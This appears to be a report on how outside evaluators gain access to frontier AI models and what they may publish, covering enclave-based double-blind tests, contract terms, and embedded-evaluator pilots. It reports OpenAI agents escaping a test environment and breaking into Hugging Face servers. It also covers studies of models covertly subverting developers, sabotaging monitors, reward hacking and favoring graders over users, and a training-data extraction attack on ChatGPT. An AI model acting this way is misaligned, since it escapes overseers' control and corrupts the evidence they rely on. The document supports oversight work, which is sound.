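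Reviewers can study training records in the same way. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes using PySyft to examine a private dataset held by the research group EleutherAI. But the basic method protects only the data's owner, who reads all the researchers' code and can refuse any question.

To hide the test as well, OpenMined combines PySyft with a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts. (Gomez and colleagues also use the term for a clean room, which relies on rules and monitoring instead.) *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how two organizations that distrust each other can use one. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, and the chip uses it to sign a fingerprint of all the software it is running. This is called attestation. Each side compares the fingerprint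 with the one it expects before sending any data. A new random number in the request prevents anyone from replaying an old answer.

A fingerprint is informative only if people know which software produced it, so ideally anyone can rebuild the software from public source code and get exactly the same fingerprint. A test then proceeds in seven steps.

1. The developer prepares its weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares its questions and scoring code.
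2. One of them rents and starts the enclave. This party can switch the enclave off but gains no other special power over it.
3. Both parties request the signed fingerprint and check it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, each uploads a mock version of its material for the other to practice on.
5. Both upload their real material and code. Either may hide parts of its code, provided that a tool confirms the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
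6. Each party reads the visible parts of the other's code and approves them.
7. The enclave runs the approved code and releases the result to whichever party or parties they agreed on.

The developer may want to hide its code to protect trade secrets, but the evaluator cannot safely approve hidden code that might copy the questions and send them elsewhere. The approved list in step 5 solves this problem by allowing the code only to multiply and add numbers inside the enclave, which makes hidden code much less worrying.

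Evaluators who use enclaves still have to trust the cloud company and the chip maker not to conspire against them, and trust that the hardware has no serious flaws. Researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which describes a prototype on Amazon's enclaves, includes the enclave's basic software in the measurement so that people can revoke trust in a version once somebody finds a weakness in it.

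### The pilots

OpenMined first tried the method on an AI evaluation in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the trial used GPT-2 in place of one of Anthropic's models and five rows of a biology dataset in place of the institute's secret questions. With everyone on the same call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the material, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time writing and approving the computation.

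The pilot showed that a company and a government body could agree on a computation and enforce the agreement. It did not protect any real secrets, because the model and the questions were already public. The evaluator could see the model's full architecture, and Anthropic could see the evaluation code. The team warned that larger tests would need many chips, whose communication patterns might leak information about the model.

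In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first test in which the developer and the evaluators each kept material secret from the other. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unreleased prompts from the industry group MLCommons, covering weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own private prompts about harmful content in the Singaporean context. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that Google could not see the prompts or the model's responses, and that the evaluators could not see the weights.

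Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) likewise write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts." This is a little too strong. Trask and colleagues acknowledge in *Double Blind Evals* that some of Google's code was proprietary and too hard to replace, so nobody could inspect all of it or check it against the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also could not rebuild every part of the system to confirm its fingerprint, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. The usual guarantee assumes that the cloud company has no reason to spy on the evaluator, but Google also owned the model, so AVERI depended partly on the company it was hiding the questions from. The arrangement was still considerably safer for AVERI than sending the questions through an ordinary interface.

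The pilot was also limited in scale, using a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would need 25 such chips just to hold its weights. Trask and colleagues plan to extend the method to clusters. They say the hardware already runs at nearly full speed, and that legal agreements and code review now cause most of the delay. NIST, the American standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations of this kind to inform voluntary standards.

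The Gemini pilot also tested the method more than the model, and Trask and colleagues report no scores. If a future double-blind test produces a surprising score, the developer will have trouble checking it without seeing the questions or the answers. The two sides could agree in advance to have a third party regrade a random sample. They would also need to establish that the model in the enclave is the one customers use. The developer could publish a fingerprint of the weights it loaded, but outsiders would still need evidence that its public service runs the same weights.

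## Who decides what reviewers may publish

In the Gemini pilot, AVERI tested a model without showing Google its questions. Most reviewers of gated evidence, however, must show the developer their report before anyone else reads it. Under this arrangement, called *publication review*, the developer has the right to ask for or require cuts. Even a reviewer who has seen every log and interviewed every engineer can publish only what the agreement allows.

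### The terms of an agreement

Suppose a reviewer writes that a company's model broke into 7 of 20 test networks. The company's monitors missed five of the seven break-ins because they read only one session in ten, and the reviewer concludes that the monitoring is inadequate. What the public reads depends on which of five terms the agreement contains.

*Correction of factual errors* lets the company object that one of the seven break-ins never finished, and send the log that proves it. This does readers no harm as long as the reviewer decides whether the correction is right, because a company with that power could call any unwelcome judgment an error.

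*Removal of confidential facts* lets the company cut the detail about one session in ten because that detail would help an attacker. The reviewer can still call the monitoring inadequate, but readers can't see why. The company can protect real secrets with a short list of confidential categories, but if "confidential" covers everything the reviewer learned from the company, it can cut almost any sentence.

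*Approval of the whole text* is the strongest power because it lets the company block a report without identifying any secret in it. If a company commissions ten reviews and blocks two of the three critical ones, the public sees eight reviews, of which 12.5 percent are critical instead of 30 percent. The favorable reviews are as accurate as before, but a reader who finds no review of a model can't tell whether nobody examined it or the company blocked the result. Announcing every review when it starts would help, as registration does for drug trials.

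Delaying publication gives the company time to repair the monitors before attackers read about them. It also lets the company launch a model before the criticism is published, so the agreement needs a maximum delay, after which the reviewer may publish without asking again.

The last term, the reviewer's right to say that something was cut, helps the reader most and burdens the company least. Ideally, the reviewer may also give the company's reason and say whether the conclusion depends on the missing text. In the example, the reviewer could write that the company had removed the main reason for the finding on security grounds. That tells readers much less than the original sentence, but they would not mistake the finding for an unsupported opinion.

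### OpenAI's terms of November 2025

In November 2025, OpenAI published a summary of how it uses outside testers, with excerpts from their contracts. Testers sign a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications "to ensure both confidentiality and factual accuracy". OpenAI approves the whole text, although those purposes would require only the power to remove confidential material and correct factual errors.

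One excerpt allows a tester to use its own work for research and teaching if the use is not commercial, does not disclose confidential information without advance written permission, and has OpenAI's written approval before any publication. Confidential information includes OpenAI's non-public models, their outputs, and any work the tester produced by using them.

A model counts as non-public if OpenAI has not released it to the general public by the proposed publication date, and the definition covers "versions and snapshots". Launching a model therefore lifts the restriction on results from the launched version, but not on results from an early version or one with relaxed refusals, which the public may never get. Those results are often the most informative, because refusals can hide what a model is able to do.

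Another excerpt treats the contract's terms and all of the tester's work product as confidential. Read literally, this would stop reviewers from telling readers which rules they worked under unless OpenAI agreed. In practice, OpenAI has let METR describe its terms and has published the excerpts itself.

Under a third, less restrictive excerpt, confidentiality lapses two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay protected as long as they remain secret. The excerpt also exempts noncommercial research on versions that OpenAI has made generally available. Testers may disclose what a law or court order requires, but they must try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceeding.

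The excerpts set no deadline for OpenAI's answer and no grounds on which it must approve a text. They also give testers no right to disclose that OpenAI cut something. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so the full contracts may contain some of these terms.

### What METR changed

METR's review of the gpt-oss experiments is the best-documented case of publication review under such terms. The nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit its post to OpenAI for review and approval. METR writes that it changed no conclusions or takeaways as a result, either in this post or in its earlier report on GPT-5, which went through a similar process. But METR made one material edit to the gpt-oss post, removing a mention of differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI requested the removal because it considers the content of pre-release drafts confidential.

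The edit was tiny, but it concerned the most contested point in the review. METR had mentioned the draft while discussing OpenAI's response to its request for clear criteria for the High threshold. Of METR's six urgent recommendations, this was the only one it rated as partially addressed. Readers now know only that the two versions differed in some way relevant to those criteria.

Keeping drafts confidential has some merit, since people write more freely when nobody will quote their first attempt. But OpenAI showed this draft to reviewers so they could suggest improvements, and comparing it with the final paper is one of the few ways to see what their suggestions achieved. METR could have described the change in a sentence without quoting the draft. It did at least disclose the edit and the reason for it, which is the only reason the edit is publicly known.

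OpenAI had also limited the scope of the review before METR started writing. Recommendations had to concern additional tests or better ways of drawing out dangerous abilities, relate to catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days using data that OpenAI could obtain. An earlier version of the guidelines had put safeguards in scope too. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. Such limits are reasonable for a company with a launch date, but they can keep a subject out of a report more effectively than any later cut, and they leave no visible gap in the text. METR listed the limits at the start of its post.

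Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who work at METR, reviewed a section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* states that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic used neither power. The reviewers made minor changes to wording and method in response to Anthropic's comments, but changed no conclusions.

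A company's veto over publication can affect a report even if the company never uses it. Reviewers who know about the veto may soften a sentence before the company sees it, and comparing the text before and after publication review would not reveal this. The statement that no conclusions changed is therefore good evidence of how the company acted during the review, but weaker evidence of what the reviewers would have written without the veto.

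### The negotiations of October 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". However, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two unnamed people familiar with the discussions, reported that both companies' negotiators had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

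Stan (2026) writes in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that both companies wanted strict control until at least October 5, so the demands continued after the public promises. One of the two people said Anthropic's talks with some reviewers seemed to have moved on by October 8. A week later Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team could publish without a company veto.

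Each company disputed part of the account. Anthropic told Reuters that the description did not fit all of its work with reviewers, and that reviewers it had worked with before decide their own methods, findings and publications. However, Stan reports that Anthropic may check and approve reports from firms new to its models until those firms know the models better. OpenAI denied seeking to approve entire reports, and said it normally cuts confidential details and lets reviewers disclose any large cuts.

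Anthropic's statement seems inconsistent with the terms that Jurkovic and colleagues describe. METR had worked with Anthropic for more than a year, yet Anthropic had the right to veto a METR review published on October 20, a week after the Reuters report. The reviewers explain that they began under older terms and expect different ones in future. Anthropic did let them decide what to publish, so its statement fairly describes its behavior, but the contract didn't give METR the right to make that decision.

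OpenAI's statement also differs from what it said in November 2025, that it reviewed and approved publications. It may have changed its policy, or its new statement may describe how it normally uses a broader power. The promise about large cuts leaves open who decides what counts as large. The cut to METR's gpt-oss post, a reference to a draft, was very small by length.

Reuters' two sources said the companies were cautious because they feared that evaluators working inside them could carry secrets to rivals. Ideas under discussion included having employees observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators placed at one company from working at another at the same time. Having employees observe would discourage frank interviews, because an engineer is less likely to describe a weak safeguard with a colleague listening. The bar on working at two companies would make evaluations hard to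 staff, since so few people are qualified, and it would prevent comparisons between companies, such as METR's study of four developers.

Reviewers can also reduce the risk of leaks themselves. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to information restricted to a small group inside the organization. Only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, and they refer to it by a codename. Outsiders cannot easily tell how well such rules work, but they address leaks without giving the company any say over findings. Fear that someone will take a training method to a competitor justifies controls on notes, devices and staff, but it is a poor argument for letting the company approve the reviewer's conclusions.

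### Reporting the conditions of a review

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluation organizations, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum requirements for outside evaluators' independence and access, and for the transparency of the evaluation. It does not cover the quality of an evaluator's tests.

Information about reviewers' working conditions is useful in any review, but readers need it most when the developer has cut the findings. Two reports could contain the same sentence, "We found no evidence that the model hides its abilities," after very different reviews. One team might have had three months, the raw reasoning and an unconditional right to publish, while the other had ten days, read a report written by the company and faced a veto. A full account of the tests would let readers see the difference, but if the developer has removed it, they can judge the sentence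 only by what they know of the team's time, access, payment and freedom to disagree.

Jurkovic and colleagues open their review by stating that they worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, that their review was "relatively lightweight", and that the company could have blocked it. A skeptical reader can then decide how much weight to give their agreement with the company. Publishing the same facts about every review would expose no legitimate secrets, since readers can't learn how a model works from the fact that the company held a veto.

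A company could keep a veto over what reviewers may publish, disclose it in every report and treat that disclosure as sufficient. Readers would then know that something was missing but still be unable to see it. Setting minimum conditions, as AEF-1 does, is therefore better than disclosure alone, provided evaluators are willing to turn down work that doesn't meet them. A small evaluator that depends on a few developers for access may find it hard to refuse.

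### When the secret is the evidence

Companies usually defend cuts to a report by saying that they remove confidential details and leave the findings intact. This works when the findings don't depend on those details. For example, a report on a hacking test rarely needs the number of chips that trained the model. But a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

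The clearest case so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, because a large speed-up could produce dangerous abilities faster than anyone can prepare for them. Competitors would want the same information for different reasons. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

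METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some cuts were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

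Anthropic's reason deserves more respect than an ordinary commercial one, because publishing a technique that speeds up AI research could help every developer move faster, including careless ones, and increase the risk that METR was studying. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives both kinds of reason for not publishing everything. Some information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The same passage can qualify on both grounds, and an outsider who sees only the redaction cannot tell which one led to it.

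The cuts matter more because the hidden evidence was ambiguous. METR writes that much of it had multiple plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both significantly uncertain. A trusted reviewer can summarize an unambiguous result with little loss, but this summary involves a good deal of judgment, and another expert with the same files might have reached a different conclusion.

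Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes a broader version of this argument. Companies do not yet make standard claims about loss of control that an auditor could cleanly verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. A model might score well on alignment tests only because it learned in training to do well on them. Cotra doubts that safety standards can develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgment. Financial auditors can issue short opinions because accountants largely agree on how to count money. Reviewers of AI risk have no comparable agreement, so their readers need to see more of the reasoning.

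Still, the redactions did not stop METR from disagreeing with Anthropic in public. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company determined to protect its reputation would have wanted to remove that second judgment, so its publication is a reason to believe that Anthropic used its power to redact mainly on evidence and did not remove METR's conclusions.

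The cases compare as follows.

| METR's review | What the company could do | What METR reported |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss methodology, October 2025 | Approve or refuse the whole post | Same conclusions; one reference to a draft removed |
| GPT-5.6, summer 2026 | Block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information | No conclusion changed |
| Anthropic's section on misalignment, October 2026 | Veto the review or redact any part | No redactions; minor edits |
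| AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact non-public information | Main conclusions published; most of the most informative evidence removed |

The number of cuts to a review is a bad measure of a company's openness, because a company could avoid cuts by showing reviewers only material it doesn't mind publishing. The October review of Anthropic had no cuts, but the reviewers had read only one document. In November, METR had far more access, and far more of its text was cut.

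With a little effort, reviewers can separate some secrets from the evidence. The size of an effect is often less sensitive than its cause. If AI tools let a company finish research projects in half the time, a reviewer could publish that figure, or a range around it, without describing the tools. Rivals would learn that such a speed-up is possible, which has some value to them, but not how to achieve it. A reviewer who finds that a cheap new training method makes a model's written reasoning less reliable could report the loss and omit the method.

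If even the size is too sensitive to publish immediately, the company could set a date for releasing it. Commercial secrets about AI lose value quickly, and ordinary confidentiality lapses after two years in one of OpenAI's contract excerpts. Two years is far too long for evidence about risk, because the models will probably be obsolete by then. A six-month delay might protect most of a commercial lead and still leave outsiders time to learn from a mistake.

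A company could also ask a second reviewer, chosen by someone else, to read the same evidence and say whether it agrees with the first. This would show how far the conclusion depends on one team's judgment without revealing more secrets to the public. Even a one-sentence statement that two competent teams disagreed about ambiguous evidence would tell the public something important.

If none of this is possible, the company may keep the evidence secret, but it should not ask the public to accept a firm assurance of low risk that rests on it. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose this rule for evidence that no outsider can examine. It applies slightly less strongly here because METR did examine the evidence.

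### Flaws found without a contract

Many testers have no agreement with the developer. A student who discovers that a chatbot reveals private data, for example, needs no approval to publish, but may have good reason to wait and some reason to fear the consequences of publishing.

Under coordinated disclosure, the older practice from computer security, whoever finds a flaw waits only until a deadline before publishing it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, made 90 days the best-known standard. If the maker fixes the flaw in time, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the fix. In July 2025 it began a trial of announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, the affected product and the deadline, but no technical details. The deadline prevents a company from postponing publication indefinitely,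 and the early notice lets the public know that a report exists.

Researchers have applied the same approach to language models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, got ChatGPT to reproduce parts of its training data, including personal contact details, by asking it to repeat one word forever. They reported this to OpenAI on August 30, 2023, and published on November 28. OpenAI had 90 days to respond but no power to approve the paper.

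AI flaws fit this approach imperfectly. A programmer can often correct a software bug with a few lines of code, but a developer may have to retrain a model to remove a bad tendency, and the new version may fail in some other way. Nobody can recall a model whose weights are public. A prompt that defeats one company's safeguards may also work on its competitors' models, so a finder who warns only one developer leaves the others exposed. If a fault appears in 1 of every 200 attempts, a developer who tries the prompt ten times has about a 95 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.995¹⁰ ≈ 0.95), so the finder's report needs to include the number of attempts as well as the prompt.

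*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) recommends three changes. Finders would report flaws on a standard form and follow agreed rules of conduct, which would make flaws easier to reproduce and sort by urgency. Developers would open broad disclosure programs that protect researchers legally. Shared infrastructure would send each report to everyone it affects, because a prompt that exposes a flaw in one company's model may also work on others.

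Without the legal protection called a safe harbor, a tester who tries to make a model misbehave may be breaking the company's terms of service, and could lose their account or be sued. Under a 2022 Justice Department policy, federal prosecutors in the United States should not charge people under the main computer crime law for good-faith security research. The policy does not bind companies, and because it concerns security flaws, someone who tests whether a chatbot encourages self-harm can't be sure it applies.

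A safe harbor is a company's promise not to sue or suspend testers for their testing if they follow certain rules, such as stopping when they reach other people's data and reporting what they find. The promise binds only that company, so a tester whose attack reaches another firm's server has no protection there. If the promise covers only people who never publish without consent, the company gains the same veto over unpaid testers that it holds over contracted reviewers. A safe harbor should allow publication after a fixed period, with a narrow exception for details that remain dangerous.

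Bad actors will also claim to be testers, and a company legitimately needs to block someone who requests instructions for a nerve agent a hundred times in one evening. Requiring testers to register before high-risk tests would solve much of this problem, but registration should not be required for every test, because someone who finds a flaw by accident has had no chance to register.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

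A company's employees can also disclose evidence. Reviewers rely on them to answer questions and explain documents. A dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 shows how uncertain the limits of that role can be.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On October 1, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff. The allegation, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026), was that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization.

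The three were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, Balesni had also worked on it, and Wang was a program manager on the safety team. On October 8 they published a four-page letter, which *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes in detail. They denied any wrongdoing in their communication with METR and denied leaking to a news site concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's latest model. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

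Their accounts differ. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that it dismissed him for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was her access to an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and that its IT staff had not completed her request to remove it. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the letter described Balesni as working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable and removing sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

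OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

Outsiders cannot settle this because neither side has published which items Korbak gave METR or what his instructions allowed. His account and OpenAI's could both be true, since someone whose job is to talk to a reviewer can still share a document without permission. The three dismissals may also have had different causes. OpenAI may have legal reasons for saying little about former employees, but its silence leaves the remaining staff to guess what they may tell a reviewer, and cautious employees will err toward saying less.

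If staff don't know what they may tell a reviewer, that could damage a review more than any redaction. Anthropic's answers to METR's questions about Opus 4.6 changed METR's assessment more than the redacted passages did, and those answers came from people who knew what they were allowed to say. A developer that admits a reviewer should tell its staff in writing who may answer questions, which subjects are closed, and who decides doubtful cases. It should also keep a record of what they hand over, which would protect employees who followed the rules and give the company evidence it could use against any who didn't.

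California's SB 53 protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but it does not list outside evaluators as recipients. An employee who takes the same concern to METR without permission therefore has to rely on the company's own rules, or on what its agreement with METR says about staff who cooperate.

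## Evaluators working inside OpenAI and Anthropic: the 2026 agreements

Korbak's job during the Hugging Face investigation was to answer METR's technical questions from inside OpenAI. An embedded evaluator depends less on such a contact because, if the company allows it, they can read the logs and find the right engineer themselves. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting outside evaluators to work inside the companies. Several published their terms, so the public can compare the agreements with the earlier promises.

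### The pledges and the conditions

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised in an essay to embed evaluators in the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised "employee-like access" on September 12. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Altman made the promise after details of the Hugging Face attack shook the AI field.

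"Employee-like access" has no agreed definition. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that access comparable to an employee's would let evaluators watch models develop during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and releases them, and speak directly to staff. Employees also come across things by accident, in a meeting or a colleague's message, that an evaluator would miss if limited to files someone had thought to put on an approved list.

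Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the case for external evaluators working inside AI companies. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then the company may have used the model internally for months, when some of the worst risks could arise, such as a model tampering with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. The problem behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so Apollo argues that tests of a final version could not have caught it.

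On September 18, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter with conditions for embedding evaluators. Dozens of people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. As The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes the letter, evaluators should have:

- the same systems, data, tools and workspaces as the company's internal assessors;
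- unhindered access to the board and other governing bodies;
- freedom to publish their results;
- independence from the company, and protection from coercion and retaliation.

The signatories also wanted each company to admit several evaluators with different specialties. METR belongs to the forum and has since agreed to work inside both companies, so it had an interest in generous terms. The conditions are still sensible because a company that controls what evaluators see and publish can largely control what they conclude.

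Four days later, OpenAI published the areas it wanted outsiders to assess and seven principles for the work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle gives the company time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. As with coordinated disclosure, the delay is fair to readers if it has a fixed limit.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (September 30, 2026) welcomed the pledges but warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the company's decisions. Apollo proposed that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims and report the results publicly. It borrowed many of the principles from auditing in other high-stakes industries and called them a minimal starting point.

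A specific claim, unlike a general invitation to look around, lets everybody judge whether the access is sufficient. But it leaves out any danger that nobody has turned into a claim. Korbak made this objection on X after OpenAI announced its agreements in November, writing that embedded auditing would work only if auditors had employee-level access, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job".

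### Four pilots at OpenAI

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyzes the internal workings of models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out common protocols for disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication.

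In the table, a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from partway through training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from their scores. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. A dash marks an unconfirmed term.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Four months | — | Six weeks from early December | — |
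| Staff | Six | — | — | — |
| Question | Do models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | How did a model misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did existing checks miss? | How well do OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | What do a model's internals reveal about problems in training? |
| Access | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records; approved employees | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models with raw reasoning; selected tests, many transcripts, safety case documents | Model internals |
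| Payment | OpenAI supplies computing; any fee unconfirmed | — | No fee; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | — |
| Staff approval | — | — | OpenAI approves each person | — |
| Publication | Two reports, with confidential details removed | After OpenAI removes confidential details | Own editorial control, with redactions; nothing on internal-only models | Some findings as the work progresses |
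| Escalation | OpenAI's general protocol | OpenAI's general protocol | OpenAI contact, then executives and a board committee | OpenAI's general protocol |

OpenAI chose evaluators with different skills, as the open letter had asked. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes thezvi, praised the choice of partners and pointed out that OpenAI had acted voluntarily. He also noted that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's earlier, much stronger pledge.

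### Transluce's terms

Transluce is studying OpenAI's tests more than its models. If a company's test for deception misses most deception, a good score is very weak evidence that a model doesn't deceive, and outsiders who see only the score can't tell that the test is flawed. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail.

Starting in early December, Transluce's staff have six weeks on site. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning. They can also examine some of the alignment tests that OpenAI applies in the later stages of training, documents from its safety cases, and many transcripts from past training and tests. Transluce may run some of its own tools and tests on the models.

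The six-week period is short and includes the end-of-year holidays. One person would need all of it to read about 3,000 transcripts, so Transluce will have to use software for much of the reading. Transluce and OpenAI have agreed that they intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

Transluce and its staff take no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI provides the computing power, devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

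Transluce will report what it asked OpenAI for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. This is one of the most useful terms in any of the agreements, because finished reports normally don't mention refused requests. It also gives OpenAI a reason to approve requests, since a published refusal to share monitoring logs, for example, would look bad. The record will still be incomplete, because evaluators can't request a test or a model that they don't know exists.

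Transluce has editorial control over its report, whereas a year earlier OpenAI said it reviewed and approved outside testers' publications. OpenAI receives the report before release and may ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. "Non-public" could cover nearly everything Transluce learns on site, so readers rely on Transluce being allowed to say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

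A stricter rule applies to models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce may test at least one of them but may not publish any results about it. Suppose OpenAI's deception test catches 9 out of 10 lies by a released model but only 5 out of 10 by an internal one. Transluce could publish the first result but not the second, and many readers would assume from the first result that the test works equally well on newer models. Transluce does not say whether it could publish the second result once OpenAI released the internal model.

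OpenAI has some reason for the rule, since a report on an unreleased model could show competitors what the model can do. But the rule removes results about the models that outsiders know least about, and Apollo argued for embedding evaluators largely because such models can be dangerous before release. OpenAI could protect its plans with a narrower rule, such as one that lets Transluce report that the test performed "much worse on at least one unreleased model" without describing the model.

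The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority over the company will be able to read the missing half of the deception result. Transluce can take disagreements about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee, and can also approach the committee directly. The committee can't replace public scrutiny, because it belongs to OpenAI's own governance and readers won't know what it does with the report. Still, giving it the full findings is better than relying on a summary written by the staff whose tests Transluce is examining.

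The final report will also describe the conditions of the work, using the AEF-1 standard. Transluce has already said that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

### Apollo's terms

Apollo's pilot is larger. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, or 24 person-months in total. The team wants to know whether models try to subvert the methods that developers use to align and control them or their successors. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) had argued six weeks earlier that a developer needs to be able to make four claims with confidence before it can safely continue. The pilot's four areas of inquiry correspond to them:

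1. Training did not reward the model for subversion.
2. Strong tests and simulated attacks do not draw it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

The four claims are narrow, but supporting them can require very broad access. Each claim is that something is absent or would be noticed, so it is only as strong as the coverage of the evidence. One transcript of a model sabotaging a monitor would disprove the third claim. To support it, Apollo needs to know about every internal use of the models and examine either all of those uses or a fair sample of them. The first claim requires evidence from every stage of training, because a faulty reward in a single stage could teach the model to deceive.

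Apollo has relevant experience. In earlier joint work with OpenAI, it found that models could increasingly favor what the grader seemed to want over users' instructions as reinforcement learning progressed. A test of the finished model would not reveal when that tendency appeared or which part of training had strengthened it. Its history of joint projects also gives Apollo an interest in keeping a good relationship with OpenAI.

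OpenAI promised access in two stages. For the first, it said it would provide selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints, relevant training data and test results, records of training changes, and its monitoring systems along with the behavior they had flagged. It also promised tools, computing power and researchers who could provide context. Apollo will publish one report on whether training rewards subversion and another on the remaining three claims, and each will list the questions Apollo could not assess.

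OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but cannot ask for cuts simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. These terms are considerably better than giving OpenAI the right to approve the whole text, though an unfavorable finding could lose its supporting evidence if that evidence is confidential.

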